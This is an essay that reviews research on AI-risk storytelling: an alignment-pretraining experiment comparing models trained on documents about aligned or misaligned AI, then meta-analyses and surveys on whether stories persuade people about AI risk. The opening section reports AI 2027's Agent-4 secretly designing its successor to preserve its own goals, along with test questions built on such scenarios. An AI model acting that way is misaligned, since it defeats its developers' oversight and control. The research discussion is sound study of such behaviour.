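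In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first controlled study of this hypothesis. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training data differed in its coverage of AI. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text after the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

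The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They had another AI write the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In that scenario, Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In the matching question, the model chooses between designing its successor to follow the developers' goals and secretly designing it to preserve the model's own goals.

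For some questions, the researchers had produced documents about similar situations. They held back the other questions to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents hadn't covered. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
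| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the model's choices worse, since removing it reduced misaligned answers by 14 to 18 percentage points. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, which disappeared on the held-back questions. Good examples had by far the largest effect.

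Before releasing a model, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away when the model represents it clearly. But the harm lasted when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training.

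The experiment has major limitations, most of which Tice and colleagues acknowledge. Their models are far smaller than the leading ones and can't carry out complicated deceptions, so the test measures which answer a model picks, not what it would do with real tools. They trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the difference could be due to chance. They also left out several kinds of further training that the leading companies now use.

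The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of stories, which matters even more for storytellers. The documents about misaligned AI included research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts as well as science fiction and film plots. The filter removed factual discussion of AI as well as stories about AI villains. If these results hold for larger models, Carlsmith's report on scheming could be as much of a problem as a novel about it, and replacing the novel with an essay wouldn't make the training data any safer.

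The researchers did test fiction on its own, but only encouraging stories. They trained models on classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn, and on almost 29,000 stories about an invented being with admirable principles. Both sets worked much less well than the direct documents. Too much of the stories may have been scenery and plot, or the direct documents may have been closer to the test questions. These results don't show how much harm a story about a treacherous AI does. But developers decide what goes into the training data, and in this experiment they would have gained more by adding accounts of AI systems that considered a harmful action and rejected it than by removing every mention of fictional AI villains such as HAL.

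## Do stories change minds more than facts or arguments?

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, direct documents improved language models' choices more than fiction did. Researchers have compared stories with facts far more often in people, mostly on subjects such as vaccination, cancer screening and prejudice. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses of these experiments, each of which pools many results into an average. The averages seem to contradict each other because the comparison groups received different things instead of a story.

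### Better than nothing, or better than facts

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that stories moved people towards the views they implied. They report the correlation between receiving a story and agreeing with it, which was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour. If half the participants received the story, a correlation $r$ converts into standard deviations like this:

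$$\text{effect in SD} = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Compared with no message or a message about something else, stories had effects of about 0.35 SD for beliefs and intentions, 0.39 SD for attitudes and 0.47 SD for behaviour, though the figure for behaviour comes from only five results. These effects are respectable, but O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) point out in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* that such comparisons show only that telling a story is more persuasive than saying nothing about the topic. Someone who has already decided to speak about AI risk needs to know whether a story would work better than a plain explanation.

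The same problem affects research on misinformation. According to the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, studies that find a benefit from correcting a false belief with a story often compare the story with no correction.

When the comparison group receives a non-narrative message, the advantage of stories shrinks. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 34 such results and found an average correlation of 0.067, or about 0.13 SD. At that size, the average person who received a story would agree with the message more than about 55% of the people who received the non-narrative version. They also calculated that the true effect in a new, similar experiment should fall between about −0.22 and 0.49 SD 95% of the time (the prediction interval), so the non-narrative version could well be more persuasive in the next experiment.

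The 34 results came from *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies. Its original analysis found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. The reanalysis found an average advantage for printed stories too, but of only about 0.11 SD. This matters for AI risk because many of the best-known stories about it are long pieces of text.

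O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 choices that a persuader might make, using 1,149 studies. The table converts some of their results into standard deviations.

| Choice | Average advantage | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Story rather than non-story | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.49 |
| Identifiable rather than unidentified victim | 0.10 | −0.35 to 0.57 |
| Vivid rather than pallid message | 0.30 | −0.34 to 0.98 |
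| Strong rather than weak arguments | 0.39 | −0.17 to 0.97 |
| More rather than less evidence | 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.86 |

On average, using more evidence had over three times the effect of telling a story, and it was one of two choices out of 30 that could be expected to help nearly every time. The ranking is rough, because different experiments on different topics tested each choice, and few persuaders would use weak arguments on purpose. A story can contain plenty of evidence, but a writer who cuts evidence to make room for a plot may lose more persuasive power than the plot adds.

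O'Keefe and Hoeken directly compared statistics with stories as evidence and found a small average advantage for statistics, about 0.09 SD, which wasn't statistically significant.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent meta-analysis, pooled 77 experiments on films, television, radio and podcasts, with 24,380 participants. Stories had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations (SD) compared with no message or an unrelated one. Their average advantage over non-narrative messages containing equivalent information was 0.23 SD, but this came from only 14 experiments. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.13 to 0.60 SD.

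These two averages come from different experiments, and the second is too uncertain to show that factual messages do almost nothing, even though stories beat facts by as much as they beat no message at all. The second average also combines outcomes with very different estimates. The estimated advantage of stories over plain messages was 0.44 SD for attitudes, with a very wide margin of error, and 0.01 SD for beliefs.

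Rahmani and colleagues also found that stories seemed to have a larger effect in laboratories than in field experiments, where people encountered them in more ordinary conditions. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, the average effect was 0.32 SD in laboratories and 0.11 SD in the field, and the field estimate wasn't clearly different from zero. Most experiments on AI stories take place online with paid participants who have to finish the text, so they may overstate a story's effect on someone reading it on a train.

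### What stories may be better at

Stories might have an advantage only for some outcomes. The health meta-analysis *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on what people intended to do. It suggests this is because beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, while intentions depend more on feeling.

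Environmental communication is closer to AI risk, since it often concerns large and distant dangers. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories increased people's perception of risk and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when they described the local area.

These results fit the near-zero advantage that Rahmani and colleagues found for beliefs, but not their large, uncertain estimate for attitudes, so the pattern is plausible but not established. If it holds for AI, a story would be a reasonable way to get people to take a danger seriously, but a worse way to help them understand why passing a test doesn't prove that a model is safe.

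Stories may also attract more people, including some who would avoid a lecture on the same subject. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that this may be the main strength of stories. Almost none of these experiments could detect it, because participants typically had to read or watch whatever the researchers assigned. In several of the experiments Rahmani and colleagues reviewed, however, participants enjoyed the story more. For example, people found a dramatised film about detecting cervical cancer more interesting than an instructional one.

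A story that is only as persuasive as a lecture will still change many more minds if ten times as many people choose it. Nobody has properly tested whether this happens. Rahmani and colleagues reviewed no experiment that both compared a story with a plain message and let people decide whether to watch. The millions of views for AI in Context's video about *AI 2027* are encouraging, but nobody knows how many people would have watched the same presenters explain the argument without the plot.

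### Experiments with stories about AI

The researchers who advise communicators to make AI risk vivid based their advice on an experiment with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short account of a harm involving facial recognition, deepfakes, a chatbot or a chemical weapon. Each harm had two versions, one about an individual victim and one giving statistics on the size of the problem. The researchers drafted the accounts with ChatGPT, then edited them so that each pair was otherwise similar.

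People were more concerned after reading either version, and the increase was significantly larger after the version about a victim. Everyone read about a harm caused by AI, so the general increase could partly be a demand effect. The difference between the versions is much better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to them. But with so many participants, even a difference of about 0.1 SD, roughly the average advantage O'Keefe and Hoeken found for identifiable victims, would be statistically significant.

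Participants also rated the accounts of victims as more vivid, and these ratings statistically explained the extra concern. That doesn't prove that vividness caused the concern, since becoming more worried might have led people to rate the accounts as more vivid.

The experiment can help someone choose whether to describe a victim or cite a statistic. It doesn't compare a story with an argument, because neither version was meant to explain the reasoning about loss of control.

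Legislators are harder to study, and the best experiment with them measured a more modest outcome than persuasion. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral facts and a link to a fact sheet. The control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

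The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked a link, registered for a webinar about AI, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, stories increased this engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices in the control group had engaged, 134 would have engaged with stories and 128 with expert information. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two approaches were equally effective.

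This is good evidence about getting attention. The emails went to real inboxes and invited people to a real event, so demand effects are much less of a worry than in a survey. But the control email gave an office little reason to click, so both increases may mainly show that an email about AI is more interesting than one about an organisation.

Engagement also isn't the same as agreement. An aide might click on the story of Robert Williams and decide that the police were to blame, or attend the webinar to collect arguments against regulation. In an article for a general audience, Schiff and Schiff write that narratives were "at least as persuasive as expert information". Their experiment supports that claim only if being persuaded means clicking a link or attending a webinar. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when many legislators had barely thought about AI,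 and its stories were about wrongful arrest and economic rivalry rather than extinction.

Neither experiment compared a story about losing control of AI with the same reasoning presented as a plain argument, so the best available evidence on arguments comes from studies that used articles, talks and explanations. These studies can at least show whether people's views change without a story.

### Articles and videos

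Alexia Georgiadis (2023) of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to inform the public about existential threats, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults before and after they read or watched one news item about AI and extinction. There were ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos increased the estimates more than articles did.

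She also asked participants to name and rank three events that could cause human extinction, and counted their awareness as increased if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. On average, 40% of participants met this standard. But someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone can put AI on the list without changing their mind much. The method also counted people who moved AI up the list as successes but people who moved it down as showing no effect, so some participants would have counted as successes even if they had all answered at random both times.

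The change in the average estimate is more informative because it also reflects estimates that fell. But there was no control group that watched a video about something else, and everyone had just answered the same question. Some of the increase is probably real, though nobody can say how much.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven media items. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0–10 scale. The organisation suggests that trusted outlets were more effective, since the items from Fox News did comparatively badly. However, two articles in *Time* produced the largest increase in estimates and one of the smallest. Yudkowsky's article raised the average by 11 points, and Barten and Yampolskiy's raised it by about 4.

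The difference may have come from the strength of the claims, the quality of the writing or the fame of the author. With only 50 readers for each article, chance could also explain some of it. Still, both are opinion articles rather than stories, and Yudkowsky's article raised estimates more than any of the three videos did.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a March 2026 talk by Soares on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes before taking questions. The book contains the story of Sable, but the event consisted mainly of arguments and replies to them.

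In the survey, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely without interference. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer.

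An increase of six points after an hour of argument is similar to what Georgiadis found after a single news item. But the Harvard audience was very unusual, because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title predicts everyone's death. For comparison, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% when a 2023 survey asked them a similar question without the assumption about interference. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are also missing from the matched group.

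The study had no control group, and Soares both spoke at the event and co-wrote the study. Attendees answered anonymously, but they knew what he hoped to convince them of. The paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses, and the event was a fairer test than a speech because Kestin raised objections. An argument presented in person, with objections, can probably raise people's estimates, but the study can't show how a story would have done with the same audience.

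### Human-like wording

Even if a plot adds little, some of the language that comes with it might have its own effect. Critics worry that words such as "think" and "decide", which stories often use, give people a false idea of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers randomly gave them a version with or without human-like wording. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

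The wording made almost no difference to what people thought about responsibility for harm, loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing or AI's effect on society. For nearly all the outcomes, the data favoured the hypothesis of no meaningful effect, rather than merely failing to show one. However, the study tested a single reading of explanatory text, not years of exposure or fiction. A novel that gives an AI a childhood and a grievance portrays AI as far more human than an article that says a model "thinks".

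Another 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, a set of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to measure the strength of the evidence. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not, and the equivalent ratio for confidence in safety testing was about 37.

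The result for society is more reliable because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing, they answered different questions each time, always in the same order, so some of the drop could have come from the difference in questions. The researchers also only compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading, so demand effects may have contributed to both results.

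People became gloomier about AI in general after reading several pages about catastrophe. The data were inconclusive on whether they also became more likely to believe humans could lose control of it, the outcome most relevant to existential risk. A survey that asked only whether AI was good or bad for society would have missed this distinction.

The Doomsday readers also used more human-like language afterwards when they described a conversation with a chatbot. They had read published non-fiction, which suggests that fiction is not the only kind of writing that encourages people to imagine AI as a person.

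### Writing a story about your own life

The system in *The As-If Machine* helps each person write their own story, whereas a novelist or filmmaker has to give everyone the same one. The paper's experiments were about science funding and satellite security, not AI risk, but they are the most careful recent test of whether a story can make an unfamiliar danger feel close.

The participant first answers questions about their circumstances. One AI component uses the answers to write the opening of a story. In it, the participant might learn that their next appointment with a specialist is 14 months away because cuts have reduced specialist training. A second component predicts how the event would affect that person, and a third turns the opening and the predicted effects into a plot. The participant then continues the story from the opening. When they pause, a fourth component uses the plot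 and the text so far to suggest the next few words, which they can accept with the Tab key or ignore.

Early testers objected when the system told them how they felt, for example by completing "I was" with an emotion they didn't have. The researchers therefore instructed it to continue the events and leave thoughts and feelings to the writer. In the experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, or about one in six. The accepted suggestions mostly supplied physical detail and the structure of the scenario, such as streets, kitchens and training grants. The participants themselves wrote more about worry and panic, and used "I" much more often.

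Participants wrote a personal story for six minutes about science funding or seven minutes about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert-written vignette, writing the story made both subjects feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed opinions about satellites much more than opinions about science funding.

The researchers' explanation is that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. Among people who hadn't used the system to write about the issue, political ideology also explained more of the variation in attitudes to science funding (3.9%) than to satellite security (0.7%). The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't experimentally vary how settled people's opinions were, and the two experiments differed in other ways.

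The two experiments measured attitudes with different questions. The science experiment asked only two, one of which was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. Imagining a long wait for a doctor gives someone little reason to change that answer. The satellite experiment asked seven, including some about spending and about voting against politicians who cut funding. The researchers examined several other explanations and found less support for them, but an experiment that used the same kinds of questions for both topics would be more convincing.

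Participants' comments show why the method worked and how it could fail. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the comments on what worked came from people who had discovered a dependence or vulnerability they hadn't noticed before, many of them involving card and phone payments. The most common complaint was implausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others said their story described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how any policy could prevent it. In one case, the system invented a phone call to an aunt who had died.

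The experiments compare one kind of story with another. No group read a plain explanation of what would stop working if satellites failed, so the results can't show that stories are more persuasive than facts. In the science experiment, the stories also differed in subject. The vignette described a girl whose cancer was cured, so its readers learned what science had achieved. People who wrote personal stories described care that came too late, imagining what they might lose because of cuts. The satellite comparison is fairer because both the vignette and the personal stories described the everyday consequences of an attack.

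It also isn't clear which part of the method mattered. The control group that used the system to write about something irrelevant shows that the effect didn't come just from writing with an AI. But the researchers didn't test having people only read a personalised story, or write a story about their own life without suggestions. Perhaps asking people to spend seven minutes imagining a day without satellites would work nearly as well. Participants answered the survey immediately afterwards, and the effect may fade.

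The method might work for some AI risks. Someone could write about a day when the AI that schedules hospital shifts, approves payments and answers the emergency line stops following instructions, and might realize how much they would depend on it. The method seems less suited to explaining how the AI came to have the wrong goal, because nothing in an ordinary person's day would reveal that. The researchers also warn that someone could use the system to make an invented danger feel personal.

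### Are newcomers easiest to persuade?

The studies of AI give no good reason to think that a story about AI risk persuades people more than a clear argument or a news report does. All three seem able to change people's views, at least for a few minutes, and the wider research suggests that stories have at most a small advantage on average. The audience may matter more than whether the message is a story. Several of the studies suggest that people who know little about a subject change their views most.

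The clearest example is Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Previous knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
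| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers didn't have more room to rise. A natural explanation is that they were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the experts had already taken them into account. But there were only 15 newcomers, and only two experts changed their answers. Attendees also described their previous knowledge after the event, when hearing so many new arguments might have made some of them think they had known little.

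Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole group. They may have understood a difficult subject better after an hour, but the 0.8-point rise is large for a single event built around one side's case.

*The As-If Machine* provides stronger evidence, because the researchers asked about familiarity beforehand and randomly assigned people to groups. In the science experiment, personal stories increased closeness by 0.55 SD over the vignette among people who knew little about science funding, and by 0.16 SD among the rest. Only the people who knew little showed a clear increase in policy support. In the satellite experiment, the estimated effects were also larger among people who knew little about the topic, but those who knew more changed their views too. The difference between them was statistically reliable only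 when the stories were compared with unrelated writing. Across both experiments, there is better evidence that stories make people who know little feel closer to a risk than that stories change their policy views more than other people's.

Schiff and Schiff's experiment suggests the same, though it measured the experience of whole states. Offices in states that had done less on AI engaged more with the emails, whether they contained stories or expert information. If the same holds for AI risk, newcomers may respond as well to any competent introduction as to a story.

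Schiff and Schiff found that well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than those with few staff, some of which meet for only about a month a year. The offices with the least access to information about AI were also the least likely to engage with it, whether it came as a story or a fact sheet.

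## Does concern become action, and what does it displace?

Most campaigners want people to at least back a law or write to someone about AI. A legislative aide who clicks on a story about AI, or a survey participant who reports more worry, has not yet done either.

Suppose Maya watches a film about an AI that escapes from its developer, and it worries her. She might then tell a pollster that AI companies should need a licence. She might go further and give $20 to a group that campaigns for licensing. A year later she might still be giving, or she might barely remember the film. People can stop at any of these steps or skip one, as when someone signs a petition to please a friend. Researchers have studied the early steps far more than the later ones, because a survey can measure worry in a minute.

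### From worry to support for a policy

Many people already agree that AI could be disastrous. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the pollsters had named the problem for them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. Without prompting, participants ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, so politicians can safely ignore voters' concern about it.

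A story might move AI up that list by frightening people. For her master's dissertation at Oxford, a student named Johanna compared fearful and hopeful messages by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

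The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was two thirds lower. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which seems to have reduced its effect. A writer who adds too much horror may lose some of the worry it creates because readers stop believing the article.

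Johanna also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Readers were more likely to want the agency if they were frightened or if they thought regulation would work, and this belief seemed to matter more than fear.

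The fear article, however, increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. This difference seems reasonable, since someone might support a pause simply because the danger feels close, whereas there is little point in creating an agency unless it can do something.

This study is a useful first attempt, but Johanna says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to be cautious. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings or beliefs that followed, so people who already liked regulation may have been more likely to say that it would work.

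Research on climate change gives some independent support for the part about belief. *Lights, camera... action?* (Howell, 2011) cites earlier studies in which a sense of agency was one of the most important factors in whether people acted to protect the environment. People needed to think they could do something about the problem and that it was worth doing.

Many stories about AI risk do a poor job of showing that action could work. In Gwern's story, the treaty misses the dangerous training run, and the overseers of the government's system hesitate until it is too late. A reader could easily finish it more frightened than before and less convinced that regulation works, though nobody seems to have tested this. A writer who wants support for a law could add a scene in which the law nearly works, or would have worked if somebody had enforced it.

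### Which danger people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that extinction is the right subject for a public campaign. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things they can't connect with their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI, but in October 2025 they did test 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans.

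They used maximum difference scaling to measure each message's potential to mobilise people. Each participant saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the messages most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Each participant did this 15 times, seeing each message a little over three times on average. A message scored well if people often picked it as most likely and seldom as least likely. A score of zero meant that people made the two choices about equally often.

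Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages well because it forces people to choose between them, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. But a ranking can't show how many people a message would persuade to act. Suppose the best message about jobs would get 6% of people to sign a petition and the best one about extinction would get 5%. Extinction could still come last, although a campaigner would hardly notice the difference. The ranking would look the same if the figures were 30% and 1%, or if nobody would sign.

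Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and the researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. People in the groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank highest but lead people to retrain rather than protest. Messages about children may be the safer choice, since all three did consistently well.

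The test also doesn't show that a long story about extinction would fail. A single sentence about extinction gives a doubtful reader no explanation of how it might happen, whereas *AI 2027* has many pages to explain it. But the test is mildly discouraging for storytellers, because the message that did most to lower the average for mental health told the story of a speaker who found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

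The four authors work for organisations that campaign or try to influence policy: the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, and they may know more than most academics about what gets people to act. But their organisations could use the findings to justify their campaigns, so it would be good if researchers with nothing to gain repeated the test.

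Their other evidence is about what people did, but it covers only Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023. They rose in late August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the resulting lawsuit over a chatbot. This was a true story about one named boy, which fits the research on identifiable victims. But a search is a very small action, and the researchers admit that search figures are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting involvement.

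Trippenbach and colleagues are themselves worried about catastrophe. They hope that anger about harm to children will lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which could also help against more dangerous systems. They accept that a campaign might instead end with age limits on chatbots. That seems a serious risk, because a parent who joined to protect a child may stop campaigning once there is an age limit.

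### From support to something that costs money

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment with American parents to test whether a story that makes people care about climate change also gets them to give anything up. Climate change resembles AI risk in that many of the people it threatens haven't been born yet.

Every parent received descriptions of two versions of 2050, one in which governments had acted on climate change and one in which they had done little. A third of the parents were assigned to read these as a formal report. Another third read letters that an AI had written as if from a person living in 2050. The rest gave their child's name, age, gender and location and chose a picture of the child. The AI then wrote their letters as if that child had sent them from the future. Afterward, the researchers asked the parents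 about their support for a package of climate policies and gave each of them a 50-cent bonus to keep or donate to a tree-planting charity.

Compared with the report, the letters raised parents' empathic concern for people living in 2050 by 0.63 points when they came from a stranger and 0.54 points when they came from the parent's own child. But policy support changed by −0.01 and −0.05 points respectively on a seven-point scale, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Donations were 3 to 4 percentage points higher, though this could also have been chance. Letters from the parent's own child were no more effective than letters from a stranger.

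These results are a good illustration of why a link between a feeling and a policy view can mislead. Parents who felt one point more empathy supported the policies by 0.52 points more. If the empathy had caused the support, the stranger's letters should have raised it by about

$$0.63 \times 0.52 \approx 0.33 \text{ points}$$

An overall increase that large is very unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.20 to 0.18. Perhaps the support came first, and parents who already cared about the climate felt more empathy for its future victims. Or the letters may have had a second effect that cancelled out the first. Powdthavee and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because parents who read letters thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did. The drop was 0.42 points after the stranger's letters, which by the same kind of multiplication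 would account for only about a tenth of a point of lost support. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

The result for donations is less clear. The confidence intervals range from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 9 or 10, and a rise of 9 would matter to a charity. A bigger experiment might have found an effect.

Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the main analysis includes only the 1,654 who opened and read both futures. This left 659 parents in the report group, but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. Random assignment probably produced groups of similar size, so the letters seem to have lost more readers. Those who finished them may have been unusually patient or interested, which makes the comparison less reliable. The report, which served as the control, also gave the same facts as the letters. If both raised support by the same amount,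 the experiment would have shown no difference.

The personalised stories in *The As-If Machine* did increase support for protecting satellites, perhaps because few people had settled opinions about the issue. Opinions about loss of control of AI may also be less settled than opinions about the climate at present, but they will become more settled as people argue about it more.

A much larger set of experiments suggests that researchers can't work out the effect on action from the effect on opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports on nearly 15,000 people who talked to AI models that tried to persuade them. The models raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence that the effects on attitudes were correlated with the effects on behaviour.

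Most studies of AI stories and articles measured opinions, so they don't show that a big rise in concern would lead to a big rise in petition signatures or donations. A story with a small effect on opinion might still get people to sign. Tappin's participants were talking with a chatbot, however, which can answer an objection or keep returning to the petition, and a novel can't. A campaigner might get more signatures by putting a specific request at the end of a story than by making the story more frightening. This would be cheap to test by giving half the readers the story with the request and the other half the story alone.

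### How long the effect lasts

All of these experiments measured people's responses within minutes or at most in one sitting. Studies of cinema audiences come closer to ordinary life, and some followed people for months.

In the 2004 Hollywood disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an ocean current and suddenly brings on an ice age. About a tenth of Americans saw it. Leiserowitz ran national surveys a week before the film's release, three weeks after and four months after, and describes them in an article also called *The Day After Tomorrow*. Of the people who had seen the film, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they intended to change their own behaviour.

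Leiserowitz concludes that films can affect society on a large scale. He may be right, but people who already worried about the climate had more reason to buy a ticket. He adjusted for political views and demographics, which removes part of this problem, but he couldn't adjust for an interest in the climate that his questions missed. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could cause a new ice age, so some of them may have taken the plot as science.

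His account gives no separate results for the survey after four months. Its best evidence on duration comes from a later study with Philip Hart, which counted visits to six websites about global warming. Traffic was higher from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. These visits were real behaviour outside a survey, but the increase lasted about a month, and much of it came before anyone had seen the film, so the publicity must have played a part. Two of the organisations didn't open their websites until the release date and missed the first week of extra interest.

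Howell followed a group of British viewers of *The Age of Stupid* over a longer period, surveying the same people each time. In the film, a man in the ruined world of 2055 looks back at real footage from the 2000s and wonders why nobody acted. At first viewers were more concerned, more motivated and more confident that they could do something, but these increases did not measurably persist over the long term. Viewers also didn't always do what they had said they would. This is evidence against the hope that seeing one good film about AI will turn viewers into campaigners, particularly since people who go to see a climate film are probably more sympathetic than average.

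The main meta-analysis on the subject seems at first to contradict her. In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) pooled 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-narrative message, immediately and again one day to six months later. The story's average advantage was 0.14 SD at first and 0.16 SD later. In the four studies that measured behaviour, the later advantage was 0.15 SD.

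But those figures measure the difference in effect between the two kinds of message, which can stay the same while both effects fade. Suppose a story at first moves people by 0.50 SD and a leaflet moves them by 0.36, and two months later those effects have shrunk to 0.20 and 0.04. The difference has grown from 0.14 to 0.16, although most of each effect has disappeared. Oschatz and Marker think the effects of both kinds of message fade together as people encounter newer messages, so their results are compatible with Howell's.

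Even the story's advantage may be less stable than they suggest. Across studies with different delays, it was 0.002 SD smaller for each extra day of delay. They describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it comes to 0.12 SD, which is most of the advantage. The comparison is rough, because it includes only 14 studies and those with long delays differed from the others in many ways. Still, communicators have reason not to count on the advantage lasting half a year.

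All but two of the studies were about health. Someone who has read a story about cancer can book a screening, which may save their life. A reader who has just learned that an AI might deceive its developers has no equivalent option. The action available is usually political, and it helps only if many other people take it too. Most AI stories are also fictional, and for fictional stories the delayed advantage was only 0.08 SD and may have been zero.

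### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

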